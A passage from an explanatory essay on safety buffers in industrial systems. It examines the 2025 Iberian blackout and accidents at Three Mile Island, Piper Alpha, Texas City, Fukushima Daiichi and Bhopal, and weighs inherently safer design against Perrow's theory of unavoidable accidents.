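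At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the rest could have lowered the voltage. Operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations, and they had to reconnect them by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the investigators' finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage rise in that time.

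### Why the automatic separations did not save Iberia

As the frequency fell, automatic defence systems disconnected customers and the pumps of hydroelectric storage plants. This would have helped in an ordinary shortage of generation, but ENTSO-E's investigators concluded that it could not stop the collapse because the cause was overvoltage. Cutting demand pushes the voltage up, because it leaves lines more lightly loaded and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, also reported that the defence systems worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. The operator has an interest in defending its own performance, but ENTSO-E's independent panel agrees with it on this point.

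The separation at the border protected the neighbours. A small area of southwest France had a brief disruption, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. But by the time of the separation, Iberia had lost a large amount of generation and was still losing more, so it could not survive as an island. As with the split lines, the separation saved only one of the two groups.

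Iberia had also separated from the rest of Europe for about an hour on 24 July 2021, with a much better result. The *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), from the EU's energy regulators' agency, ACER, records that some customers lost power but that there was no major damage. Opening the same boundary can therefore contain a failure or leave one side to collapse, depending on the condition of the grid at the time. ACER's main lesson was that grids must keep small local generators from disconnecting during a separation. Such generators disconnected again in 2025.

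UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the claim that a lack of inertia caused the collapse. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the capacity of Spain's links to its neighbours would not have stopped the blackout or sped up the recovery (The Sun Malaysia, *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*).

Faster voltage control addresses the cause more directly, and the investigators recommend updating the defence plans to deal with rapid voltage changes. Albustami and Taha developed a method that predicts which relays an event will trip and searches for a fast adjustment of reactive power that would prevent those trips. In simulations of four standard test grids, the adjustments prevented the trips in every case that the method classified as feasible. On a larger simulated grid that reproduced the Iberian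 mechanism, the method identified the event that starts the cascade. It requires the locations and settings of the relays, and the operators lacked much of that information before the blackout.

Links to other grids help a collapsed grid recover, because power stations generally need outside electricity to restart. Red Eléctrica described the connection with France as crucial to the recovery, which took about 17 hours. A plant that isolates itself from a failing grid faces the same problem if its own generators later stop, so it needs either a safe way to reconnect or a generator that can start without outside power.

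## What do accident investigations show about buffers?

A buffer calculation assumes that gauges show the true level, valves close when signaled, and faults can't reach the backup equipment. At least one of these assumptions was false at Three Mile Island, Piper Alpha, Texas City and Fukushima Daiichi.

### Three Mile Island: a safety system turned down

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators could no longer carry enough heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water grew hotter and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to relieve it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The pressure soon fell, but the valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

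The Three Mile Island plant had two buffers against a coolant leak: the water already in the cooling system and pumps that could inject more at high pressure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) estimated that about 32,000 gallons (121 m³) escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The injection pumps started automatically after two minutes and could supply about 1,000 gallons a minute, three times the average loss. Within a few more minutes, the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

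The operators were watching the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's water. A high level there normally means the system has plenty of water, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely. But the water around the reactor core had begun to boil, and the steam was pushing water into the pressuriser. The level rose as the reactor lost its coolant, so the operators drained off still more. They also believed the relief valve had shut, because of a light on the panel. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

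Other instruments showed signs of the leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept that pipe at around 200°F for some time, so the shift supervisor put the reading down to leftover heat. At 4:11 an alarm reported high water in the sump of the containment building, the thick concrete structure around the reactor. Shortly after 5 am the main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. More than 100 alarms had sounded early on, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind.

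By about 6:15 the water had dropped below the top of the core. The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22, which stopped the leak. At about 7:20 they turned the injection pumps up again, but only for 18 minutes, and they did not restore a strong, sustained flow until 8:26. They had more than two hours after the valve stuck to prevent the damage, over four times the 30 minutes that Britain's ONR now uses as its design period. More time might not have helped, because they misunderstood the fault and kept the injection flow low. ONR also expects that operators should not be able to switch off a safety system that is responding correctly. This addresses the problem more directly than a larger stock of water would.

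The containment building worked better, but not entirely as intended. Its pipes were supposed to close automatically to isolate the building, but at this plant only high pressure inside it triggered the closure. The operators ran cooling fans that kept the pressure low, so the building was not isolated for nearly four hours. Since 1975 the NRC had required new plants to isolate on any two of three signals (pressure, radiation and the start of emergency cooling), but it had exempted plants that already had construction permits. The Commission concluded that the delay made little difference, because radioactive water kept leaving through a pipe that operators reopened after the building was isolated.

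Even so, only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine (a curie is a unit of radioactivity) escaped in the first month. The reactor's cooling system retained 7.5 million curies, and the water in the containment building retained another 10.6 million. Iodine stays in water, so the building was not the only reason so little escaped. Gases that dissolve and react less readily escaped in much larger amounts, between 2.4 and 13 million curies.

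Distance was the last buffer. The NRC required a zone of low population around each reactor, which had a 2-mile radius at Three Mile Island. During the accident, NRC officials considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away. The Commission recommended abandoning the zone and planning for a range of accidents, especially smaller and more likely ones. It also called for better operator training, inexpensive improvements to control rooms, and thorough study of how minor equipment failures combine.

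### Piper Alpha: fires fed from other platforms

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, used pumps to move condensate, a liquid made up mostly of propane. On the evening of 6 July 1988, one of these pumps stopped. Operators tried to start the standby pump, unaware that maintenance workers had removed its relief valve and covered the opening with a metal plate. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate probably leaked past the plate before the explosion at about 10 pm (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018).

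The standby pump was supposed to be isolated for maintenance, but nobody had locked its valves. Once operators reconnected the air supply, they could open the valves with buttons beside the pump. The permit that recorded the missing relief valve was in an office outside the control room, filed by trade instead of by location. A solid plate bolted into the pipe, or two closed valves with an open drain between them, would have been a much stronger barrier.

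The blast on Piper Alpha broke through walls designed to withstand only fire and ruptured a line in the next module, which started an oil fire. The fire heated three gas pipelines that joined the platform to others. *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) gives the amount of gas in each, and Macleod and Richardson report when the pipelines burst.

| Pipeline | Length (miles) | Gas in the line (tonnes) | Time of rupture |
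|---|---|---|---|
| From the Tartan platform | 11.5 | 450 | 22:20 |
| To the MCP-01 compression platform | 33.5 | 1,280 | 22:50 |
| To and from the Claymore platform | 21.5 | 260 | 23:20 |

Together the pipelines held almost 2,000 tonnes of gas, more than 60,000 times the estimated first leak. Each had an emergency shutdown valve on Piper Alpha, which could keep gas out of the platform's equipment but couldn't stop it from escaping if the pipe broke between the valve and the sea. A valve on the seabed would have left much less gas to burn. According to the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, Cullen recalled in 2018 that managers had rejected seabed valves and fireproofing as impractical.

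Miles of open water protected the Tartan and Claymore platforms from the fire on Piper Alpha, but their oil still flowed into the export pipeline that all three shared. The shutdown valve on Piper Alpha's branch apparently failed to close tightly, so some of that oil flowed back onto the burning platform. The first explosions had cut communications. Tartan began to stop its oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00.

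Macleod and Richardson argue that stopping the flow earlier would probably have made a difference, because the burning oil weakened the gas pipelines. But there was little time to do so, since they also write that Piper Alpha was doomed once the first gas pipeline burst, only 20 minutes after the explosion. The other platforms would have had to recognise the emergency and stop the flow well before then, without hearing from Piper Alpha. Emptying the gas pipelines would have taken far too long. The useful buffer here would therefore have been an automatic one, such as a tight valve or a signal that stopped all three platforms when one of them failed.

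The platform's fire pumps might also have delayed the ruptures by cooling the pipes, but they delivered no water. Staff switched them from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the sea, because the pumps could suck a diver towards their inlets. Other platforms did this only when divers were near the inlets. On Piper Alpha the pumps were on manual most of the time, and on the night of the accident smoke and fire kept people from reaching them. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Cullen found that the practice had continued despite a recommendation to change it. He also found that scale (mineral deposits) would have blocked many of the spray heads even if the pumps had started.

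The distance between hazardous and essential areas of the platform had shrunk over the years. The platform was designed for oil, and when Occidental, the operator, later added gas treatment, it put the new equipment beside the control room and beneath the electrical supply, the radio room and the living quarters. The original walls and layout did not suit the new risk of explosion. Smoke covered the helicopter deck within about a minute, which ended the plan to evacuate by air. Smoke inhalation caused 109 of the 167 deaths.

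Cullen's 106 recommendations included requiring each operator to produce a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that it had identified and controlled its major hazards. He also wanted each platform to have a refuge as a temporal buffer, where people could survive long enough to escape.

### Texas City: a column that filled unseen

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit that contained a distillation column about 52 metres tall. In normal operation, liquid should fill only about the bottom 2 metres. The operators pumped liquid into the column for more than three hours while the outlet at the bottom stayed shut.

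The column's empty upper part acted as a buffer, like the spare space in the example plant's tank. But the level gauge covered only the bottom 3 metres or so. Once the liquid rose past that range, the gauge's reading drifted slowly downwards while the column kept filling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005), US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigators found that the gauge, an alarm and a control valve were already faulty, and that the unit should not have started up.

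When the operators finally opened the outlet, their sensible correction triggered the overflow. The hot liquid leaving the column passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the overfull column suddenly received much hotter liquid. Its contents boiled and swelled into the pipe at the top. Perrow cites this kind of waste-heat link as a source of complex interactions.

Relief valves opened to protect the column from the pressure and sent the liquid to a drum with a vent stack open to the air. CSB's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* describes a geyser-like release from the stack. The vapour ignited, killing 15 workers and injuring 180. BP's interim *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* concluded that a flare, which burns waste gas at a controlled point, would have reduced the severity of the accident. This is plausible if the flare system also had a vessel large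 enough to catch the liquid before it reached the flame.

All the deaths occurred in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum. Most of the people in the trailers were working on a different unit. The explosion also heavily damaged a trailer 600 feet (183 metres) away, so moving the nearest trailers a short distance would not have been enough. The CSB reported in 2007 that BP had adopted a policy of removing trailers from hazardous process areas and had promised to eliminate the type of vent that released the liquid. The CSB also urged the industry to write new rules for placing trailers.

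### Fukushima Daiichi: separate generators, one flood

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off all outside electricity to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. *Accident Review*, by the plant's operator, TEPCO, reports that the three operating reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started automatically. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the site.

The six units had 13 emergency generators, according to a table from ICTP, a physics research centre in Trieste. Three of them, at Units 2, 4 and 6, were cooled by air, so they did not depend on the seawater pumps along the shore. The air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 stayed dry but could not supply power, because floodwater had reached the switchgear that distributed it. Separate generators with different cooling systems therefore failed for the same reason, as the cables had at Browns Ferry.

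| | Units 1–4 | Units 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground level above the sea | 10 m | 13 m |
| Depth of floodwater | Up to about 5.5 m | Up to about 1.5 m |
| Generators that could still supply power | 0 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| State before the earthquake | Units 1–3 running, Unit 4 without fuel in its reactor | Both shut down for months |
| Result | Three cores melted | Both reactors safely cold after nine days |

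The surviving generator was the air-cooled one at Unit 6. It stood above the basement in a separate building, and its switchgear stayed dry. Unit 5 had lost all its own generators, so operators used connections between the two units and temporary cables to carry electricity from Unit 6 to instruments and pumps at Unit 5. Both units had also lost their seawater pumps, so workers had to install temporary ones before they could cool the reactors fully.

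Neighbouring units elsewhere on the site were also electrically connected, but this could not help when both units in a pair had lost power. A cross-connection is useful only if the fault that disables one end leaves a working supply at the other.

Another link at the same site, the exhaust stack shared by Units 3 and 4, did harm. Hydrogen from Unit 3's damaged reactor flowed through the pipework into Unit 4's building and exploded there on 15 March, although Unit 4's reactor contained no fuel. The valves along the route were designed to open when they lost power, which suits a ventilation system that must keep running but gave the hydrogen a clear path. The explosion at Unit 1 on 12 March also spread damage, tearing up cables that workers had just laid to restore power to Unit 2.

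The time available differed greatly between reactors. Unit 1 lost effective cooling almost as soon as the tsunami arrived, and its fuel probably began to suffer damage within hours. For much of that time, managers believed an emergency condenser was still cooling it. Steam-driven pumps kept Unit 3 cool for about a day and a half and Unit 2 for nearly three days, but staff working amid debris, radiation and further explosions could not bring in other cooling before the pumps stopped.

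Several things besides the surviving generator helped save Units 5 and 6. Their fuel had been cooling for months and gave off far less heat than the fuel at Units 1 to 3, the units stood on higher ground, and both still had working batteries. Even without the generator, operators would have had more time than their colleagues had at Unit 1. The evidence that the cross-connection helped is strongest at Unit 5, which had no other working source of alternating current, but nobody can say exactly how long Unit 5 would have lasted without the connection.

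In 2008, TEPCO engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company did not build defences against one. A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was foreseeable and preventable, and called for a more independent regulator. Japanese rules that took effect in 2013 require plants to have stronger tsunami protection and to keep mobile power supplies away from the reactors.

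### The ways buffers failed

Each accident defeated several buffers, and not all in the same way.

| | Missing | Used up unseen | Bypassed or turned off | Lost to a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Automatic isolation on radiation | Water in the reactor | High-pressure injection | |
| Piper Alpha | Seabed valves, blast walls | | Fire pumps, isolation of the standby pump | Control room, radio and power |
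| Texas City | Flare | Empty space in the column | Start-up checks on faulty instruments | |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Adequate flood defences | Cooling at Unit 1 | | Generators and switchgear |

In three of the four accidents, people did not know that a store was running out or that cooling had stopped. A stuck gauge had the same effect at Buncefield. Doubling the size of the store would have delayed the damage without correcting the mistake. The Texas City operators might have filled a taller column too. Direct measurement would be cheaper and probably more effective, using a sensor on the valve itself or a gauge that covers the column's full height. A simple second check is to compare how much liquid has entered a vessel with how much has left.

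People usually bypassed a buffer for an understandable reason. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they were protecting the cooling system, and the fire pumps on Piper Alpha were set to manual because they could have injured a diver. A better design removes the conflict between keeping a buffer available and preventing another harm. Piper Alpha's pump inlets already had grilles, but these did not fully protect anyone within 5 metres. Switching the pumps to manual only when divers were near the inlets would have left them on automatic the rest of the time. At Bhopal in 1984, several protective systems were also out of service when they were needed.

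Shared causes of failure are harder to find when engineers inspect one piece of equipment at a time. A generator at Fukushima could pass every test and still depend on switchgear in a basement that could flood. To find such dependencies, an engineer has to trace each function from its power supply to its final effect and identify everything along the way that a single flood, fire or explosion would reach. On Piper Alpha, the same check would have shown that an explosion in the gas equipment could reach the radio room above it.

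### How far the evidence goes

The records for all four of these buffers come from disasters, and investigators rarely write long reports about faults that a barrier contained. Suppose emergency valves are signaled to close 1,000 times and work 990 times. If only the ten failures lead to accidents, every accident report describes a failed valve, even though the valves work 99% of the time.

A single accident report can't establish a barrier's reliability, because engineers also need to know how the barrier performed across many real demands or realistic tests. If a valve fails on 1% of demands, the chance that it works 298 times in a row is 0.99²⁹⁸, or about 5%. So a plant needs roughly 300 closures without a failure before it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%.

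One accident also cannot establish how often such accidents happen. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island noted that a 1974 risk study implied the United States should have expected an accident like this one within its first 400 reactor-years of operation. One accident fits that estimate, but by the usual statistical test, one event in 400 reactor-years is also consistent with a true rate between about one in 70 and one in 16,000 reactor-years.

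Claims that a buffer would have prevented an accident are counterfactual, and some have much better support than others. The Commission found that leaving the injection pumps on at Three Mile Island would have prevented core damage, even with the relief valve stuck open. The case for this is strong because the pumps were working and could supply more water than the reactor was losing, and only the operators' decision had to change.

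The argument that the fire pumps would have helped on Piper Alpha depends on more conditions. The pumps had to start, the water pipes had to survive the explosion, enough spray heads had to be clear, and the water had to cool the gas pipelines enough to matter. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold only 24% of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate how quickly confidence in a counterfactual should fall as steps are added.

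The Commission calculated that even if the fuel had melted through the reactor vessel, the containment building and the rock beneath it would probably have held most of the radioactivity. But it acknowledged that it had not examined further operator errors during such a meltdown, or weaknesses where pipes and cables passed through the containment walls. The result also applied only to that plant and the rock under it.

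Investigators can also agree on the events and disagree about the cause. In its final report on Texas City, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), BP stressed that staff had failed to follow procedures. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* (2007) traced the accident to failings throughout the company. Its account of cost-cutting and production pressure explains why the faulty instruments were there, so it is more useful to a designer than a list of individual errors. BP also had an obvious interest in blaming lower-level staff. At Three Mile Island, the Commission criticised instruments that went off their scales, while one of its members, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, argued that the instruments had enough range but the control room displayed only part of it. On his account, the plant needed a better display rather than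 instruments with a wider range.

### Near misses and plants that survived

A few cases supply part of the missing comparison. In September 1977, the type of relief valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island did the same at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators at both plants misread the rising pressuriser level and interfered with the injection pumps. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. The Three Mile Island reactor was at 97% power and lost water for 142 minutes.

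The two plants differed in both heat and time, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each contributed. The comparison does show that the operators at Three Mile Island were not the only ones to make their mistake. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in writing that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, but nobody gave the operators clear new instructions.

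The 2018 explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, can be compared with the earlier one at Texas City. It injured dozens of people but killed nobody. The CSB records that the refinery had moved contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s and, from 2013, required blast-resistant ones during major maintenance. This fits the case for separation, though the two explosions were different and luck may have played a part in where people were standing. Spacing did not protect a tank of hot asphalt about 60 metres away. A fragment punctured it, and the spilled asphalt later caught fire.

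The 2011 tsunami is unusually informative because it struck several nuclear plants at once. At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, the water disabled most of the seawater pumps, but one outside power line still worked. Staff used it, with kilometres of temporary cable, to restore cooling to all four reactors within days. The Onagawa plant stood on ground almost 14 metres high when a tsunami of about 13 metres hit, and its reactors also reached safe shutdown. The plants differed in design as well as in height and power supply, but their outcomes suggest that even one source of electricity that the flood can't reach can be enough for safe shutdown.

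Routine records could eventually provide more cases. After Piper Alpha, Britain's safety regulator began to collect reports of offshore oil and gas leaks, as Cullen had recommended, including leaks that never ignited. Analysts can use these reports to count the leaks that might have become disasters. To judge a particular buffer, they also need to know whether it was called on, whether it worked, how much time or stock remained, and whether something else would have stopped the fault anyway. A plant can record all of this every time a shutdown valve closes or a tank keeps a unit running through a stoppage elsewhere.

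## Can buffers add danger, and are some accidents unavoidable?

A tank that gives operators time also holds material that can escape. This hardly matters if the material is water. At a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, a tank held methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off a vapour heavier than air.

### The store at Bhopal

At the Bhopal plant, methyl isocyanate (MIC) was an intermediate, a chemical that one unit makes and another uses up. Storing it allowed the two units to run at different times. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), the Bhopal plant was storing a large quantity on the night of 2 December 1984, although it was not making any.

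Water entered a storage tank and reacted with the MIC. The reaction gave off heat, the pressure rose, and shortly after midnight a safety valve opened. Staff had moved the refrigeration that would have slowed the reaction to another part of the plant. The scrubber that should have neutralised the vapour was not active, and the flare that should have burned the rest was out of service because of a corroded pipe. An emergency water curtain was too small. More than 40 tons of MIC escaped into the poor neighbourhood around the plant. Close to 3,800 people reportedly died immediately, and *Accidents, Normal* puts the death toll at 4,000 to 10,000.

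All these protections depended on someone keeping them in working order. A smaller stock would have limited the release whether they worked or not. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, had argued for smaller stocks in a 1977 lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak". He wanted engineers to remove hazards where they could, instead of adding equipment to control them. Engineers now call this inherently safer design. The National Research Council lists four strategies for it: less hazardous substances, smaller quantities, milder conditions and simpler plants.

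Three years before the lecture, an explosion at Flixborough in England had killed 28 people. Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* explains that the plant converted only 6% of its hydrocarbon feed on each pass and recycled the other 94%. Nearly 17 tonnes therefore had to pass through the reactors for every tonne that reacted.

The excess at Bhopal was methyl isocyanate held in a storage tank. Nuclear Engineering International argues that storing the chemical was convenient but not essential, and that without the tank the plant would have held only a few kilograms of it, in a pipeline. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* reports that many companies reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates within a year of the disaster. The speed of these cuts suggests that many of the stocks had been larger than production needed.

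### What a smaller store costs

Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, had a similar design and later belonged to Rhône-Poulenc and then Bayer. The table shows the National Research Council's figures for MIC at Institute, converted to tonnes, and the stock divided by average daily production.

| | Largest stock | Yearly production | Days of production in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its peak | 450 tonnes | More than 18,000 tonnes | About 9 |
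| 2008 | 90 tonnes | About 4,500 tonnes | About 7 |
| Bayer's 2009 plan, at the 2008 rate | 18 tonnes | About 4,500 tonnes | About 1.5 |

The fall from 450 to 90 tonnes greatly reduced what could escape, but it barely changed the buffer time, because production had shrunk almost as much. Bayer's plan would have cut the buffer time as well and left less than half the amount that escaped at Bhopal. In 2011, after local residents sued, Bayer gave up its plan to restart MIC production.

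The plant had kept a week's stock because its units ran on different schedules. The MIC unit worked best running continuously. Some of the pesticides needed MIC for only four or five months a year, and the unit making the insecticide carbaryl stopped for 3 days after every 12 to clear out solids. With less storage, all these units have to stop and restart more often.

These stops have their own risk, because accidents are most likely during start-up and shutdown. In 2008 an explosion during the start-up of a pesticide unit at Institute killed two workers. Debris struck the shield around a nearby MIC tank but did not damage the tank.

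If nothing else changes, a store one-fifth the size fills and empties about five times as often. Suppose the expected harm from leaks, *L*, is proportional to the size of the store, and the expected harm from start-ups and shutdowns, *S*, is proportional to their number. The smaller store is then safer overall if

*L*/5 + 5*S* < *L* + *S*,

which means that *S* must be less than one-fifth of *L*. MIC probably meets this condition easily, because one leak can kill thousands. A mildly flammable solvent may not.

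Storing less of a hazardous chemical can also shift danger from the plant to the delivery route. If the site buys the chemical from a supplier, it may need more deliveries, and towns along the route are usually less prepared for a leak than the town beside the plant.

### Keeping the time without the hazard

A producing unit that can slow down needs less storage. In 1993 Rhône-Poulenc modified the MIC unit to run at reduced rates, so that it could follow demand more closely. Suppose carbaryl takes 60% of the MIC. When the carbaryl unit stops, the other units still need the remaining 40%, and an MIC unit that can slow to a third of its full rate can match that demand without any stored MIC.

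DuPont went further after Bhopal. It had been buying MIC from Institute, but restrictions on transporting the chemical led it to develop its own process in Texas. The process makes MIC as a gas and feeds it almost immediately into the pesticide unit, so only a few pounds are present at any time. The two units must shut down together because the MIC has nowhere else to go. But an orderly shutdown requires a buffer for only minutes of production, rather than days. At Institute's average rate in 2008, five minutes' production was about 43 kilograms, so a small vessel of neutralising liquid could absorb the MIC while the unit producing it shut down.

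By Perrow's definition, DuPont tightened the coupling. The plant is still safer in the most important way, because even if every protection fails, there is very little MIC to release. But Bayer's analysis found that the process would not have suited Institute. The process produced less pure MIC, especially at start-up, and the impurities would have spoiled another pesticide, aldicarb. Institute also made aldicarb in batches, which would still have required some storage.

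A plant could also keep its buffer stock at a less dangerous point in the process. DuPont's process first makes a liquid called N-methylformamide and then turns it into MIC. A plant using this process could store N-methylformamide instead of MIC. The liquid can injure unborn children, but it boils at a much higher temperature than water, so most of a spill would stay where it fell rather than form a drifting cloud. A company could also store more finished carbaryl, which is only moderately toxic, so that the carbaryl unit could run all year at a rate that suited the MIC unit.

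Avoiding the intermediate altogether can bring back older problems. Until 1977, the Institute plant made carbaryl without MIC, but that process corroded equipment, produced more waste and had a yield of 86%, compared with 92% using MIC. The plant switched to MIC partly because of pressure to reduce pollution.

Rhône-Poulenc also considered giving each of four pesticide lines its own MIC generator. If each line held a quarter of the stock and was as likely to leak as the original store, leaks would be four times as frequent but at most a quarter of the size, and the expected amount released each year would stay the same. The change would be worthwhile if only a large release could reach the town, but the company decided that four generators were too complicated.

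### Safeguards that start accidents

In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside Fermi 1, a demonstration reactor in Michigan, and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues note that designers had installed the zirconium as an additional safety feature.

An added device is worthwhile only if it prevents more accidents than it causes. Suppose an accident would happen once in 10,000 years, and a device stops 90% of such accidents. The device prevents about one accident every 11,000 years. If it causes an equally bad accident more often than that, the plant is safer without it. A device that guards against a very rare event therefore has to be extremely unlikely to fail in a harmful way, and nobody can confirm this from a few years of operation.

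One safeguard can also block another. A 2010 review of accident theories by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, describes a gas blowout beneath the Snorre A oil platform in November 2004, with 261 people aboard. The crew shut down the main power supply so that it could not ignite the gas, but they needed that power to pump heavy drilling mud into the well and stop the flow. They couldn't bring in more mud either, because a supply ship might have ignited the gas. They eventually regained control with mud. Each precaution was sensible, but nobody had planned for needing the power and having to switch it off at the same time.

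Written procedures can cause similar trouble. Rules are a cheap way to add safeguards, but SINTEF warns that they can become too numerous for operators to find or follow. Staff then quietly break some to get the work done, and managers no longer know which precautions are in use.

### Slack that hides a fault

Suppose a leak reduces the flow from the example plant's reactor by 1 m³ an hour, from 30 to 29. Without a tank, the column's operators might notice the drop at once. A half-full tank would make up the difference and keep the column running normally for 30 hours. A low-level alarm set at 10 m³ would sound after 20 hours, by which time 20 m³ would have leaked. An alarm for a small but lasting drop in flow into the tank could reveal the fault within an hour or so.

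Automatic controllers can hide faults too. If a cooler is slowly clogging, the controller opens the water valve wider and the temperature stays normal. The operators see nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to rise. An alarm on the valve's position would give them earlier warning.

Spare equipment can also encourage people to take risks. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints each had two rubber seals. Managers launched it in cold weather in 1986 partly because they expected the second seal to hold if the first failed. Both seals failed, and the shuttle was destroyed.

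### Slack that managers remove

A buffer costs money every day but may be needed only once in many years. If a plant needs a reserve once in 20 years on average, a manager who stays in the job for five years has a 78% chance of never needing it. A manager who cuts the reserve will therefore probably save money and leave before the plant needs it.

At Bhopal, investigators found reduced staffing and poor maintenance as well as the missing refrigeration. Dulac and colleagues quote a similar account of NASA, which needed frequent shuttle flights to justify its funding. The faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing, and budget fears gradually weakened vital procedures. Before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station construction deadline.

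Kletz also wanted smaller stocks, so a cut made for safety can look like one made to save money, but the two differ in whether anyone has checked what the stock was for. DuPont removed its store of MIC and used a process that did not need one. A company that drains a tank to save money but keeps the same fast process loses the time it had to respond. Draining a tank of emergency cooling water also loses that time, and Kletz's argument gives no reason to shrink such a tank.

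Since 1992, US rules have required hazardous plants to review certain changes before making them. The law behind the rules lists changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities. It does not list staffing, although an operator with time to investigate an odd reading is also a buffer. Companies could set a minimum for each reserve of stock, time and staff, and require the same review before anyone lowers it.

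### Perrow's case for unavoidable accidents

For Perrow, the trouble with safeguards is part of a more general argument:

1. Any part of a plant can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies. In a complex plant, small failures sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. In a tightly coupled plant, the effects spread before anyone understands them.
3. Added safeguards make the plant more complex, which creates more possible combinations.
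4. Some accidents are therefore impossible to prevent, however hard people try.

Counting supports the claim about unforeseen combinations. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible sets of three failures and 41 billion sets of four. An analyst who checked one set every second would need five years to check the sets of three and 1,300 years to check the sets of four. Most sets are harmless, but nobody can examine them all to find the dangerous ones. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island and argues that operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

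Parts can interact in unforeseen ways even when none of them is broken. Leveson and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but the software took it to mean that the craft had landed and shut the engines down too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so a spare copy of either would not have helped.

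Designers don't have to foresee every combination of failures to limit the damage. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink. Distance and small inventories work in the same way, and so does a wall, unless whatever starts the accident also destroys the wall.

Perrow also argues that a tightly coupled plant needs central control, because its response to a failure has to be fast and coordinated. If the plant is also complex, the people closest to the equipment need to make the decisions, because only they can make sense of an unexpected fault. Perrow doubts that one organisation can do both.

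Accidents that are impossible to prevent can still be rare. If 400 plants run for 40 years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident every year, the chance of at least one accident is 80%. If better buffers cut the yearly risk per plant to 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to 15%. Perrow could still call an accident inevitable in the long run, but most people would see a large difference. His argument does not include a minimum accident rate that safety measures cannot get below.

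Perrow also does not think that every disaster was unavoidable. In *Accidents, Normal* he excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger from his theory because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He explains that disasters on Bhopal's scale are rare because they need a large release, the wrong weather, a crowd nearby and no warning, all at once. A US government study counted 17 releases in 20 years that had the same potential as Bhopal but lacked the other conditions.

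### Does every safeguard add complexity?

Dulac and colleagues object that redundancy is not the only remedy, which applies to the third step of Perrow's argument. Perrow himself recommends looser coupling, but the objection still holds, because one safeguard that simplifies a plant is enough to show that the third step isn't always true.

Removing the heat exchanger between the example plant's reactor and column is such a safeguard. The plant has one less piece of equipment, and a fault in the reactor no longer reaches the column as cold feed, but the column needs more fuel. Moving a storage tank farther away adds some pipe but no new logic. DuPont's process needs no refrigerated MIC tank with its own pumps and alarms.

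Other buffers do add complexity. A new tank needs level gauges, vents and valves, and an automatic isolation valve can close when it shouldn't. Engineers therefore have to judge decoupling one design at a time, by counting the failure paths it removes and adds.

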